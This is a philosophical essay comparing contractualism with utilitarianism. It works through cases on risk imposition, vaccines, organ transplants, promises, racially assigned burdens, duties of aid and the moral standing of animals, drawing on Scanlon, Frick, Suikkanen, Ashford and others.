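The ex ante contractualist values each child's prospects under Chance at 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. The ex post contractualist considers the children who will die. With a million children, some almost certainly will, since the probability that Chance kills none of them is less than 1 in 10^400.

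| Choice | Utilitarian | Ex ante contractualist | Ex post contractualist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limp or Chance | Chance | Chance: complaints of 1.99 against Limp, none against Chance | Limp: complaints of 8 against Chance, 2 against Limp |
| Limp or Gene | Gene | Limp: complaints of 8 against Gene, 2 against Limp | Limp: complaints of 8 against Gene, 2 against Limp |
| Chance or Gene | Either | Chance: complaints of 9.99 against Gene, 0.01 against Chance | Either: complaints of 10 on both sides |

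In each pair, one view disagrees with the other two. The ex post contractualist disagrees on Limp or Chance, the utilitarian on Limp or Gene, and the ex ante contractualist on Chance or Gene. These verdicts depend on how bad the limp is. If it lowered a child's score by less than 0.01 on the ten-point scale, Limp would offer better prospects than Chance and a higher total than either alternative, so all three views would favour it.

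Frick's main argument for the ex ante verdict starts with a single child. If she were the only one at risk and we cared only about her, we would choose Chance, because 9.99 is more than 8. Her prospects don't change when 999,999 other children are in the same position, and the same reasoning applies to each of them. So Chance is the best option for every child, as far as anyone can tell. If we choose Chance and a child dies, we can truthfully say that we did what was in her interest when we had to choose, which we couldn't say to any of the million children if we chose Limp.

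Rüger finds this argument "very seductive", although he thinks contractualists should reject it. The argument does make the ex post verdict on Limp or Chance look bad, because a theory that requires us to justify ourselves to each person recommends a policy that every one of them had reason to vote against.

Frick also thinks ex post contractualists miss a difference between Chance and Gene. Under Chance, we know only that someone or other will die, whereas under Gene there is a particular person who we know will die.

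### Gridlock or cost-benefit analysis

The problem with the ex post view extends far beyond vaccines. Almost any useful activity will kill someone if enough people do it for long enough, and the view lets that person veto the activity as if they had known in advance that it would kill them. Fried calls the result "moral gridlock", a phrase borrowed from John Broome.

Scanlon took the ex post view in 1998, but he didn't want to forbid ordinary building work. He thought a company could put up new transmission towers to improve television reception, even though some worker would probably suffer as badly as Jones. He required adequate precautions and the workers' consent, and he distinguished failing to prevent an accident from refusing to help someone in need. Fried points out that the company could prevent the accident too, by not building the towers. Calling the precautions adequate means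 that further safety isn't worth what people would give up for it, and Scanlon's theory was supposed to replace this kind of weighing.

An ex post contractualist can reply that prohibitions also kill people. If nobody may drive, some heart attack patients won't reach hospital, and they have as strong a complaint as the man with the dog. The number of people on each side could then break the tie. This reply might justify allowing ambulances and lorries full of medicine, but not holiday flights or a sharper television picture. Scanlon has since abandoned the ex post view, and Rüger notes that Scanlon credited an early version of Frick's article for the change.

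Fried's dilemma for contractualists is that, while the ex post view rules out too much, the ex ante view rules out too little. If everyone faces the same risks and benefits, the principle that gives each person the best prospects also has the highest expected total, since the total is one person's prospects multiplied by the number of people. That is why the utilitarian and the ex ante contractualist agree about Limp or Chance. Contractualists would then have arrived by a new argument at cost-benefit analysis, the method of adding up a policy's expected gains and losses across everyone.

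In *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, James (2012) takes the ex ante side and tries to show that it isn't utilitarianism in disguise. He separates "bad aggregation", which utilitarians permit, from "good aggregation", which public life can't do without. On his account, officials may use a rule that adds up costs and benefits if it improves everyone's prospects and nobody has a reasonable complaint about the risks he has to bear. They may not aggregate without a justification that each person can accept. This requirement makes a practical difference in the choice between Limp and Gene. Cost-benefit analysis favours Gene by almost two million units, but the thousand children whose genes doom them can reject Gene.

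So the two theories agree only when risks fall evenly, or almost evenly. Fried thinks this is the normal situation for accidental injury, because we seldom know who is in more danger than average, or can't act on that knowledge systematically. That seems hasty, since people who live beside a chemical works know that they run a greater risk than people across town.

When risks fall unevenly, contractualism can again end up forbidding ordinary activities such as flying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who wants nothing to do with modern life and lives under a flight path. Falling debris might kill him, and he gets no benefit from air travel, so he has a complaint against flying even before anything falls. Contractualists could answer by testing a broader principle that lets people pursue their own aims even when this puts others at slight risk. Jeb benefits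 from that principle because it also protects his way of life. But the broader the principle, the more evenly its risks and benefits are likely to be spread, and the harder it is to distinguish from a utilitarian one. Contractualists need a reason for choosing that level of generality other than that it permits air travel.

People also differ in how much they mind risk. Scharding (2020), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, objects that some people could reasonably reject the thresholds that ex ante contractualists set for acceptable risk. An extremely cautious child might prefer the certain limp in Limp, although Chance has a higher expected value (9.99 rather than 8). Contractualists set aside peculiar tastes, but it is less clear that caution about dying counts as one.

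### A mine and a roulette wheel

In 1998, Sophia Reibetanz described a case in which it seems wrong to discount by probability. A hundred labourers are working in a field that contains an unexploded mine. Only one other person can disarm it, and doing so will certainly give him pneumonia. If he doesn't, the mine will seriously injure exactly one labourer, and nobody knows which. The injury is ten times as bad as the pneumonia.

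- Counting the pneumonia as 1, the rescuer's complaint against having to disarm the mine is 1.
- Each labourer's ex ante complaint against leaving it is 1/100 × 10 = 0.1.
- The ex post complaint of the labourer who steps on it is 10.

The ex ante view excuses the rescuer, while the utilitarian and the ex post contractualist both require him to disarm the mine. Most people would agree that he must. James suggests that ex ante contractualists can treat the case as an easy rescue. The labourers need help, each runs a substantial risk, and helping is a mild burden, so James would not discount their claims by each person's exact chance of being the victim. This gives the right answer, but ex ante contractualists then need to explain why they may discount claims so precisely in other cases.

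Reibetanz proposed a restricted ex post view. If we know that someone will suffer a harm, we give that person's complaint its full weight even if we can't identify them, but we discount the complaint if the harm might not happen to anyone. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, objects that this gives too much weight to the difference between certainty and near certainty. Suppose a coin toss is certain to benefit one person and harm another, whichever way it lands. If we add a remote possibility that the coin lands on its edge and harms nobody, the restricted view stops counting the loser's complaint in full, although nothing important has changed. Frick's Chance vaccine case has the same feature, since there is a remote possibility that every child will survive.

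Steuwer develops his own view from three cases by Michael Otsuka. In each, the government can stop a deadly pathogen only by causing a man in Florida to lose a leg or by exposing forty million Californians to a risk of death.

- **Dust.** A dust cloud will kill exactly one Californian, who already has a rare genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who it is.
- **Wheel.** A giant roulette wheel will pick one Californian at random and kill him.
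- **Guns.** Each Californian faces a separate gun with a one in forty million chance of firing. The probability that at least one person dies is 63%, and the probability that at least two do is 26%.

As far as anyone can tell, each Californian's risk is one in forty million in every case. If we judge by what we know about each named person, the Floridian always has the stronger complaint. But Steuwer argues that in Dust, one Californian was already certain to die if the government released the dust, whether or not anyone could name her, so she can object to a 100% risk. In Wheel, no particular Californian is certain to die before the wheel spins. Steuwer's "objective" ex ante view therefore uses the chances that exist in the world when these differ from our own uncertainty.

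| View | Dust | Wheel | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Spare the Californians | Spare the Californians | Spare the Californians |
| Ex ante, using what we know | Spare the Floridian | Spare the Floridian | Spare the Floridian |
| Ex ante, using objective chances | Spare the Californians | Spare the Floridian | Spare the Floridian |
| Ex post, with full weight only for certain harms | Spare the Californians | Spare the Californians | Spare the Floridian |
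| Ex post, discounted by the chance that anyone dies | Spare the Californians | Spare the Californians | Spare the Californians |

The last row follows a principle that Steuwer thinks ex post contractualists should adopt. They would treat "the worst-off Californian", whoever that turns out to be, as a person with a complaint. In Guns, they would discount that complaint by the 37% probability that nobody dies, but it would still be much stronger than a complaint about losing a leg.

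Otsuka thinks the Floridian should lose his leg in Wheel as well as in Dust. Steuwer disagrees about Wheel, for a good contractualist reason: no actual person can say that the government chose certain death for her. But his view has an awkward consequence for vaccines. Suppose Chance fails in one child in a thousand because of an undiscovered gene. Chance was always certain to fail in the children who carry the gene, so their complaints count in full, and we have to choose Limp. Many everyday risks are probably like this. Someone with an undiagnosed allergy may be certain to react to a drug that is very safe for everyone else. Rüger doubts that physical chances exist at all. If they don't, every risk is like Dust, and the objective view leads back to gridlock.

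### Learning the names

Ex ante contractualists who rely on what we know have a different problem, because what we know can change. In Rüger's version of the vaccine case, doctors test all the children and find exactly 1,000 for whom Gene won't work. Then the computer fails and they lose the names. Each child now has a 99.9% chance of being safe with Gene, so the ex ante contractualist prefers it to Limp. If a technician recovers the file, the contractualist has to switch to Limp, even though the vaccine is the same and the same 1,000 children will die from the virus if they get Gene.

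He makes the reversal more vivid with a hostage case. A villain has put 26 people in glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of thick glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose glass will shatter and disfigure the people inside. If you don't choose, he will kill everyone. Disfigurement lowers a person's well-being from 10 to 9.5.

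If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, her complaint is 10 and each of the others has a complaint of 0.5. Ex ante and ex post contractualists would both save her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which box.

- If he shoots at the weak box, each hostage's prospects are 25/26 × 10 = 9.62.
- If he shoots at the strong boxes, each hostage's prospects are 25/26 × 9.5 + 1/26 × 10 = 9.52.

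The ex ante contractualist now tells him to shoot at the weak box, and Zeta dies. The utilitarian would let her die in either case, since the totals are 250 and 247.5, while an ex post contractualist would save her in both. Only the ex ante verdict depends on whether you can see through the glass, and Rüger finds that dependence impossible to justify.

Frick discusses a related case in which a test could identify the vulnerable children but would be very expensive. He thinks we may skip the test and use the vaccine, because we can tell each child that, on the information we could reasonably be expected to pay for, it was very likely to help her. This is plausible when the test is expensive. But suppose you could make the boxes transparent by pressing a button. If you press it, you will save whoever is in the weak box, so each hostage's prospects fall from 9.62 to 9.52. Before you press it,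 all 26 have reason to ask you not to. An ex ante contractualist might therefore have to avoid learning whom her choice will kill, which is hard to reconcile with respect for that person.

She can reply that common sense also treats people differently once we know who they are. Kamm thinks a town may let its ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. But she doesn't think the town may forbid a driver to brake for the pedestrian in front of him, even if the five patients in the ambulance will die if he brakes. Running the risk was in the pedestrian's interest when the town adopted its policy, but it clearly isn't once the ambulance is about to hit that pedestrian.

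Fried accepts that most people react this way, but she attributes the reaction to horror at seeing an imminent death. The pedestrian would have agreed to the rule a year earlier, and Kamm needs to explain why the pedestrian's later opinion should override her earlier one. The cases also differ in a way unrelated to risk, because a driver who doesn't brake runs someone over, whereas someone who distributes a vaccine that doesn't work merely fails to save a child. The case of the lost file of names is a better test because it involves no killing, and the reversal is much harder to defend there.

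### Curing one person or protecting many

Health services face a version of this problem whenever they divide a budget between treatment and prevention. Suppose a hospital can either cure one patient who will otherwise die or vaccinate 1,000 people who each have a 1% risk of dying from the same disease. Vaccination should save ten lives. But the patient's ex ante complaint is a hundred times as strong as anyone else's, so under pairwise comparison the hospital should cure him.

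John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, connects such choices with a problem that the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose raised, in which saving the greater number conflicts with saving those most at risk. John thinks the ex ante view captures our intuitions in many of these cases, though perhaps not all. He concludes that the view identifies something that matters in the ethics of risk, but that other things may matter too.

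In the abstract of an undated talk, Rahul Kumar says that critics have the implications of contractualism backwards. James lists him as a defender of a fully ex ante version, but Kumar argues that contractualist reasoning requires vaccinating when that would save more lives than curing. He finds it harder to explain why curing the patient seems acceptable when both options would save equally many, and for that he turns from permissibility to a broader ideal of how people should relate to one another. If he is right, the sick patient's certain death can't settle the matter simply by outweighing each of the smaller risks in turn, so his view must depart from the pairwise comparison above.

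Tomi Francis deals with the same problem within limited aggregation. Suppose 100 Texans will certainly die unless you save them, and there is a one in 10,000 chance that all eight million New Yorkers will die. You can remove only one of these dangers. Removing the risk to New York saves 800 lives in expectation. Yet if we discount each New Yorker's claim by its probability before asking whether it is relevant, it is a ten-thousandth as strong as a Texan's and seems as trivial as a claim to avoid a headache.

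Francis argues that we should decide whether a claim is relevant before discounting it by its probability. Each New Yorker stands to lose her life, which is plainly relevant to someone else's death. After discounting, the New Yorkers' claims are equivalent to 8,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 800 deaths, against 100 for the Texans, so you should protect New York. This keeps headaches from outweighing a death while still letting small risks of death count.

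The distinction seems right for pandemics and nuclear war, where millions of tiny risks could all come true together, but it fits less well with how people think about their own lives. In Norcross's example, five million people each run a one in a million risk of death to avoid a day-long headache. On Francis's view, you should remove this risk from all of them rather than save one stranger, but under limited aggregation you should save the stranger rather than spare them all the headache, even though each of them would rather avoid the headache than the risk. An ex ante contractualist who cares about what people have reason to want for themselves will find that hard to accept.

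### What the victim can still say

Some contractualists want both prospects and outcomes to count. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes a "risk-acknowledging" ex post view, which compares both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live under. Living under a risk can be a burden even for someone who is never hurt, for example if he has to plan around it. How much such a view permits depends on the weight it gives to these risks. If an actual death always counts for more than the risks, holiday flights are still hard to justify.

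More recently, Endörfer (2025) has objected in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that the ex ante view can't explain why we owe compensation to the victims of useful but risky activities. If the man with the dog had no reasonable complaint against the risk when he faced it, it isn't clear what his family can appeal to now. James's notes suggest a reply, since he treats compensation as a question about what people could reasonably expect others to do after the accident. A compensation scheme could also work like insurance. Everyone who drives pays a little and anyone might need the money, so the scheme improves everyone's prospects.

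That reply works best when the people who pay are also the ones at risk. Airline passengers would pay for damage to Jeb's farm, and none of them expects debris to land on their own property. Jeb's ex ante claim to compensation is as small as his risk, so it might not outweigh even a modest charge on each ticket. Yet he seems to have a better claim to the money than a passenger who chose to fly.

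## Do promises and control over one's own body count against the greater total?

In most of the cases so far, utilitarians and contractualists disagreed about how to combine the same losses. They can also disagree about what a person may object to. You can object to a stranger taking your kidney, or to a friend breaking a promise to you, even if someone else would gain more than you would lose.

### The surgeon

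In Transplant, a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy man for his organs. If each of the six could live another 40 years, killing him would save 200 years of life and lose 40.

A utilitarian who wants to forbid the killing has to find more than 160 years' worth of harm elsewhere. In real life there is plenty, because transplants fail, murders come to light, and people who fear their doctors stay away from hospitals. In *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants*, Howard Nye asks whether attacking someone differs in itself from harming her as a side effect, or whether the two merely tend to have very different chances of doing harm and good. If only the odds differ, our horror at the surgeon may be a sensible habit that misleads us in this case. But once we stipulate that all five operations will work and nobody will find out, the act utilitarian has to approve. Some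 do, pointing out that before any of the six knew who would fall ill, they all had reason to want the surgeon to operate, because it would raise each person's chance of survival from 1/6 to 5/6.

This case is also a problem for contractualists. The healthy man can object to a principle that lets the surgeon kill him, but each of the five can object to a principle that requires the surgeon to let him die. Each of the six stands to lose 40 years, so pairwise comparison ends in a tie, as it did with the swimmers on the rocks. Scanlon's new way of counting people then breaks the tie in favour of the five. When one of the five rejects the principle that protects the healthy man, only the healthy man's life counts against the rejection, and the life of any other patient offsets it. So if only survival were at stake, contractualism would require the surgeon to kill the healthy man.

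Considering people's prospects doesn't rule out the surgeon's plan. Suikkanen (2004), in *What We Owe to Many*, argues for saving the larger group of swimmers because we choose principles before we know which group we will be in, and saving the larger group gives each of us the best chance of surviving. The same argument favours the surgeon's plan. Suikkanen also lets people complain about living in insecurity, and nobody wants to live among surgeons who might kill him. But if security were only a matter of the chance of dying, such killings could make everyone more secure. Suppose that 50 people die each year for lack of an organ in a town of 60,000, and that surgeons could save them all by killing 10 healthy residents. Each resident's yearly risk of dying in one of these ways would fall from 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 6,000.

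In *Contractualism*, Suikkanen suggests that contractualists could give people a stronger complaint against being killed than against being left to die. This has some appeal, since a torture victim seems to have more to complain about than someone who suffers similar injuries from a lightning strike, a comparison made in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But the suggestion works best under strict pairwise comparison, where a slightly stronger complaint defeats any number of weaker ones. If several deaths can together offset one killing, being killed must be more than five times as objectionable as being left to die to stop the surgeon from killing one person to save five patients, and the multiple must grow with the number of patients.

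The suggestion also assumes much of what it was supposed to explain. Brad Hooker, a rule utilitarian, has objected that contractualists who build moral distinctions into their account of reasonable people assume what they later claim to derive. Suikkanen thinks contractualists can reproduce any plausible moral view by adjusting which burdens count, and that consequentialists can do the same by counting killings themselves as bad outcomes. So stipulating that being killed counts for more gives no reason to prefer contractualism. Suikkanen also mentions that the surgeon could object to having to kill someone. That would explain why nobody may require a reluctant surgeon to operate, but not why a willing surgeon may not operate.

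### Does the surgeon's intention matter?

Defenders of the doctrine of double effect would say that the surgeon acts wrongly because he aims at the man's death as a means. Under this doctrine, causing a harm that you foresee but don't intend is sometimes permissible when causing the same harm intentionally would be wrong.

Scanlon rejects the doctrine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from his 2008 book, in which a dying patient asks for the only drug that will relieve her pain, although it will also kill her. Her doctor might give it to relieve the pain, to end her suffering by hastening her death, or to inherit her money. Wanting the inheritance reflects badly on him, but most people think it is permissible for him to give her the drug whatever his reason.

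Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, traces the doctrine to how we judge character rather than acts. She describes a surgeon who lets the five patients die only because he wants a promotion and a senior colleague believes in the doctrine. His motive is appalling, but few of us would say he should therefore have killed the healthy man. This example is fairly convincing evidence that a bad motive doesn't by itself make an act wrong.

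Without the doctrine, Scanlon needs another explanation of why the surgeon may not operate. In *Intention and Permissibility*, he considers the idea that a doctor may let one patient die to save five but may not kill one to save five. His later case of the doctor who withholds a drug so that he can use the patient's organs counts against both this idea and Suikkanen's suggestion, because the doctor seems to act wrongly although he kills nobody. Scanlon's explanation is that doctors have a duty to treat their patients, and that prospective patients could reasonably reject an exception for cases where a patient's organs would save others. On this account, the intention to take the organs is wrong because the act is wrong.

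This explanation covers both the killing and the withheld drug, but it depends on what the prospective patients have reason to want. They accept that a doctor may give a scarce drug to five people instead of one, presumably because each of them is more likely to be among the five. Each is also more likely to need an organ than to lose one to the surgeon, so if they can still reject the exception, they must care about something besides their chance of survival.

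The denial creates a problem in cases of war. Suikkanen compares a pilot who bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will destroy the school next door, with a pilot who bombs a school to terrorize the enemy. If the effects on everyone are the same, it is hard for a contractualist to condemn only the terror bomber. Suikkanen proposes that being the target of an intention to kill is an extra burden. But the children could hardly tell what the pilot intended, and an attack does not become permissible because he changes his intention on the way. Scanlon could more plausibly say that the principles permitting the two attacks differ in their general effects, since a principle that permits bombing schools to lower morale puts children at risk wherever there are schools.

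### Grey's organ

In Parfit's Case One, Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. The case involves no killing or deception. Suppose Grey would lose 5 years and White would gain 20. A utilitarian would favor the transplant because it adds 15 years in total. Pairwise comparison seems to support it too, since White's complaint about missing out on 20 years is stronger than Grey's about losing 5. Yet most people think that Grey may keep the organ, though giving it would be admirable.

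Parfit thinks Scanlon's view requires the transplant. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon replies that Parfit considers only how one transplant would affect Grey and White. He compares this to a mistake Mill found in Bentham, who looked at the consequences of particular acts and overlooked what Mill called security, which includes being able to count on how others will treat us. If White could claim the organ because he would gain more from it, everyone would have to live with the possibility of such claims on their organs, money, time and energy.

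People don't know in advance whether they will need an organ or have one that someone else needs. Scanlon therefore asks whether wanting to be able to demand other people's organs is a sufficient reason to reject a principle that lets people keep their own, when the same person also wants to keep his.

Scanlon adds that the ability to demand organs is worth less than it seems. White could keep Grey's organ only until someone else would gain more from it. With a 10% chance of losing it at the end of each year, White could expect about 8.8 years from the organ instead of 20. Scanlon sees the same mistake in Kant's example of a man who borrows money with a promise he doesn't intend to keep. The man's plan works only if people generally don't think such promises are permissible, just as White gets the full 20 years only if people are allowed to keep the organs they have.

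This argument doesn't settle the matter by itself. White's organ goes to someone who gains more years from it than White loses, so each transfer raises the total, and people would on average live longer under the rule that Scanlon rejects. White could also propose that nobody may reclaim an organ once it has been transplanted. Scanlon then needs the value of being able to count on keeping one's organs to outweigh a longer average life.

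Choosing between a claim on other people's organs and secure possession of one's own might seem to involve no moral judgement, because each person could ask purely for his own sake which he would rather have. Scanlon thinks that either choice could be reasonable. But if so, someone who prefers the claim cannot impose that preference on everyone else, since others have reason to want to decide for themselves. This favours letting Grey keep his organ, and people who like the exchange could still set up a voluntary scheme. It also means that deciding what should apply to everyone involves more than deciding what one wants for oneself, so Scanlon can no longer be assured that the answer involves no moral judgement.

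Scanlon admits that there is a "mismatch in clarity". It seems obvious that Grey may keep his organ, but much less obvious how the reasons for wanting security compare with the reasons for wanting help. He replies that if Grey's right to the organ is simply a moral fact, White can ask why he should accept that right when he loses 20 years of life because of it. That is a fair challenge to anyone who starts with rights. But the mismatch is a particular problem for Scanlon, because he wants to describe what we are thinking about when we judge an act wrong, and hardly anyone needs to estimate the value of security to see that Grey may refuse.

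Scanlon can also appeal to the value of security to explain why the surgeon may not kill. If surgeons were allowed to kill for organs, the townspeople would be less likely to die, but none of them could rely on others to treat his body as off limits. A utilitarian can count the fear this would cause, and Mill thought security an especially important part of well-being. But if the surgeon kills only once and in secret, there is no such fear to count. The contractualist considers a principle that permits secret killings, and people who knew that others accepted it would have good reason to be afraid.

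### Promises

Suppose you promised Dora help that would do her 10 units of good, but the same help would do Eli 11. The act utilitarian tells you to help Eli unless breaking the promise would do more than 1 unit of further harm. Dora's disappointment and the loss of trust may well do that much harm, though they might not if she would never find out.

Scanlon's account of promises starts from the fact that people want to be able to give assurances and rely on them. Suppose you assure someone that you will do something permissible unless she releases you, and you have good reason to think she wants the assurance and may rely on it. On his account, you must then normally do it. You can't complain much about this burden, because you could have avoided it by not giving the assurance.

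How much must someone else need your help before you may break your word? Scanlon rules out both extremes:

- If promises always bound us, a person in desperate need could reasonably reject the principle, because it would make you leave him in trouble to keep a minor appointment.
- If you could break a promise whenever somebody else would gain more than the promisee would lose, assurances would be worthless, and anyone who wants to rely on them could reject the principle.

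A principle that nobody could reasonably reject lies somewhere in between and allows exceptions for serious need, but Eli's extra unit is far too small to justify one. Scanlon doubts that anyone can state the exact threshold in advance. Judging an exception means asking both how much good it would do and how much it would weaken people's general ability to rely on promises.

The philosopher W. D. Ross also thought that a promise usually binds us but sometimes gives way to an urgent need. He held that we have to judge in each case whether the duty to keep promises or the duty to help others is more pressing. Scanlon thinks it is more informative to compare people's reasons for and against allowing a particular exception. He anticipates the complaint that this merely restates what we already believe about promises, and replies that he is explaining why we should believe it. His explanation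 seems better here than in Case One, because the verdict is unclear in the same cases where the reasons are hard to compare, such as when we ask how ill a stranger must be before you may miss a friend's wedding to help.

Promises to the dying are a harder test. Suppose an old man makes you promise to bury him in his home village, and after his death you could secretly bury him nearby and give the money you save to a good cause. He can't be disappointed, and if nobody else knows, no trust is lost. A utilitarian will probably tell you to give the money away. Scanlon thinks the answer depends on how much reason we have to want promises that bind people even after we die, compared with the good that breaking them would do. He admits that the answer may not be clear, but thinks this explains why the question seems difficult.

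### Burdens assigned by race

A factory has to put 10 of its 100 workers on permanent night shifts, which reduce each one's well-being by 5 units. The manager can draw lots or assign the shifts to the 10 workers who belong to a racial minority. The total loss is 50 units either way. If the time and trouble of drawing lots reduce well-being by even 1 unit, the utilitarian has to prefer the racist rule unless it does further harm. In any real factory it would do further harm, by causing humiliation and anger and encouraging racism elsewhere. We can reduce these effects by supposing that the manager never tells anyone how he chose.

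Comparing losses of well-being doesn't help the contractualist either, because someone loses 5 whichever rule the manager follows. But as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's lawn example, a minority worker can object that the racist rule is disrespectful. He would have no such objection to a lottery.

The disrespect in the racist rule seems to be a separate objection from the workers' prospects. Someone who judges complaints by prospects might try to do without it, since each worker expects to lose 10% of 5, or 0.5, under the lottery, whereas each of the 10 minority workers expects to lose 5 under the racist rule. But if the manager assigned the shifts to the 10 workers whose surnames come first in the alphabet, each of them would also expect to lose 5, and while that might be unfair, it would not be nearly as insulting.

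Critics can ask whether contractualists are now assuming what they need to explain. If a worker may reject the rule because it is unfair, its unfairness already explains why it is wrong, and we could skip reasonable rejection. The encyclopedia's reply is that the worker objects to the weight the rule gives his race, not to its overall unfairness, which we can't know until we have compared everyone's complaints. This is a good reply only if we can say what is bad for him about that weight without first calling it wrong. Perhaps we can, since people would have reason not to want others to rank them as inferior even if they had never formed a view about whether the rule was moral.

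### Does the collapse of rule utilitarianism threaten contractualism?

Rule utilitarians also want to say you should keep your promise to Dora. They can argue that people do more good by following a rule of keeping promises than by breaking them for every small gain. But if breaking this promise would do more good, their reason for having the rule is also a reason to break it. A rule utilitarian could add an exception for cases like Dora's, but she would then have the same reason to add one wherever breaking the rule does more good. The amended rule would require exactly what act utilitarians recommend. Critics therefore say that rule utilitarianism collapses into act utilitarianism.

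Scanlon argues that contractualism doesn't collapse into a theory about single acts. It would do so only if nobody could reasonably reject an exception that allowed breaking a promise whenever this would benefit someone more than it hurt the promisee. But people want a principle about promises partly for the security it gives, which no single kept promise provides, and anyone who gives weight to that security can reasonably reject such a broad exception.

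Scanlon makes a similar point about rules that exist by convention. Someone who secretly uses a banned spray that damages the ozone layer does nobody noticeable harm, and an act utilitarian may have no objection. Scanlon thinks that if we need some practice to prevent a serious harm, and people widely accept one that is neither unfair nor needlessly burdensome, it is wrong not to comply. This principle still permits some acts that would cause chaos if everyone did them, such as driving through Harvard Square at five every Wednesday morning.

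Rule utilitarians can use much of this defence. Suikkanen explains in *Hooker’s Rule-Consequentialism and Scanlon’s Contractualism* that Hooker compares whole moral codes by the value we could expect if 90% of each new generation internalized them. If nearly everyone had learned to break promises for slight gains, promises would be worth little, so Hooker's best code would not contain that exception either. The only possible deep difference Suikkanen finds between the two kinds of theory is how they rank the codes.

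A rule utilitarian who thinks that only well-being matters cannot give a good reason to follow the best code when breaking it this once would do more good. Hooker may have one, because he presents his theory as an impartial explanation and justification of our moral convictions, which need not commit him to maximizing well-being in every act. Scanlon's reason is that Dora could reject any principle that lets you break your word, and that we have reason to live with others on terms they could not reject. So contractualism avoids the collapse, but it isn't the only theory about rules that can. Parfit argued that the best versions of contractualism and Hooker's theory also agree on which rules to choose.

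### Aid to distant strangers

In Peter Singer's example, a passer-by can save someone from drowning in a pond with little sacrifice, and utilitarians and contractualists agree that he must. Contractualists who hope that security also protects people from the demands of charity can't apply Scanlon's argument about organs here, because being able to count on rescue is worth just as much to you even if you may have to rescue others.

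Singer thought that people in rich countries are in much the same position towards people dying of poverty as a passerby is towards a child drowning in a shallow pond. A utilitarian should keep giving until giving more would endanger her own basic needs or her ability to earn. Many people find this absurdly demanding, and it is a common reason for looking for another theory.

In 1998 Scanlon derived the Rescue Principle, under which it is wrong not to prevent something very bad from happening to someone if you can do so with a slight or moderate sacrifice. This could still require a lot of anyone who keeps meeting people in need. Suppose each gift of £50 saved a life. Someone who gave £50 a week for 40 years would give £104,000. Contractualists can add up these gifts because they all come from one person. But each person left without help would die, and very few of us would rather die than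 lose £104,000 over 40 years.

Ashford (2003), in *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism*, argues that in the world as it is, contractualist duties of aid are not significantly less demanding than utilitarian ones. Her Stringent Principle requires you to make even a great sacrifice, such as giving away most of your income and spending much of your spare time campaigning, if it prevents something very bad from happening to someone. It is hard to see how you could reasonably reject this principle as long as your sacrifice is significantly smaller than the harm it prevents.

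The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers several replies. One is that your money is yours, but owning something doesn't free you from a duty to give it away, and people with nothing could reject a system of property that leaves them with nothing. Another is that a principle that leaves no room for your own projects fails to respect you as a person, but a starving person can say the same about a principle that lets you ignore her. Thomas Nagel suspects that, in the present state of the world, someone could reasonably reject any principle of aid, because it would ask too much of the rich or do too little for the poor.

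Scanlon now largely accepts that contractualism is demanding. He denies that you must always give up a smaller benefit so that someone else can have a larger one, because people have reason to want security from open-ended demands. But he allows that more specific duties to aid may be quite demanding, and he counts the sense that we should do more as a point in favour of his theory. The appeal to security is a limited defence against Ashford. It gives you a reason to reject unpredictable claims on your time and property, but a fixed contribution of a third of your income would be predictable. You would have to object to the size of the contribution instead, and giving up that much income is a small burden compared with dying.

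He also thinks there are options besides paying and refusing. Someone who often walks past a dangerous pond should help to get a fence or a lifeguard, and people in rich countries should similarly help to establish ways of sharing the work of aid. How much this would achieve is partly an empirical question. Wenar, in *What we owe to distant others*, thinks contractualism clarifies our duties to the distant poor but criticizes moral theorists for relying on simple assumptions about how the rich can help.

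Ashford's more surprising claim is that a plausible utilitarianism would become much less demanding in a better world, whereas contractualism would remain exceedingly demanding in any world we could realistically bring about. Pairwise comparison could have this result. Suppose extreme poverty is gone, but one patient has a rare disease that a million people could cure by giving up 1 unit of well-being each. If his life is worth 10,000 units, a utilitarian would say they shouldn't contribute, because together they would lose a million units to save 10,000. Under pairwise comparison, they must contribute, because his complaint of 10,000 is compared with each contributor's complaint of 1. The contributions could add up if there were many such patients, but even after helping 5,000 of them, each contributor would have lost only half as much as any one patient stood to lose.

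## What is owed to animals and to people who may never exist?

Contractualism and utilitarianism also disagree about who can have a complaint. Contractualists judge a principle by the objections individuals could make to it. A stranger dying of poverty can object to a principle that lets you ignore her, but a pig has no view about principles, and someone who never comes into existence has no views at all. Utilitarians don't need anyone to object, because they count well-being wherever it occurs, including in animals and in people who will live centuries from now.

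### The sow and the customers

A farmer can keep a sow in a crate too narrow for her to turn around, or in a pen with straw. Crates make pork slightly cheaper. Suppose the crate lowers the sow's well-being by 500 units over her life, and the lower price raises the well-being of each of 100 customers by 1 unit.

The utilitarian compares 500 with 100 and tells the farmer to use the pen. A contractualist who thinks that only people can complain finds that each customer has a complaint of 1 against paying for the pen and that nobody has a complaint against the crate, so nobody can reject a principle that permits the crate.

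The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a remedy that Scanlon suggested in 1998. We could imagine a trustee who speaks for the sow and ask whether the trustee could reasonably reject the principle. If the trustee's complaint has the same weight as a person's, the comparison is 500 against 1.

| Number of customers | Utilitarian | Contractualist, people only | Contractualist, with a trustee |
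|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Pen | Crate | Pen |
| 1,000 | Crate | Crate | Pen |

With a thousand customers, the utilitarian switches to their side, because their total benefit from cheap pork now outweighs the sow's suffering. Under pairwise comparison, the trustee wins however many customers there are. Contractualism with trustees can therefore protect animals better than utilitarianism does. It may protect them too much, since any number of people would have to put up with a moderate pain to spare one mouse a slightly worse one. A contractualist could give the mouse's complaint less weight, but she would have to justify how much less.

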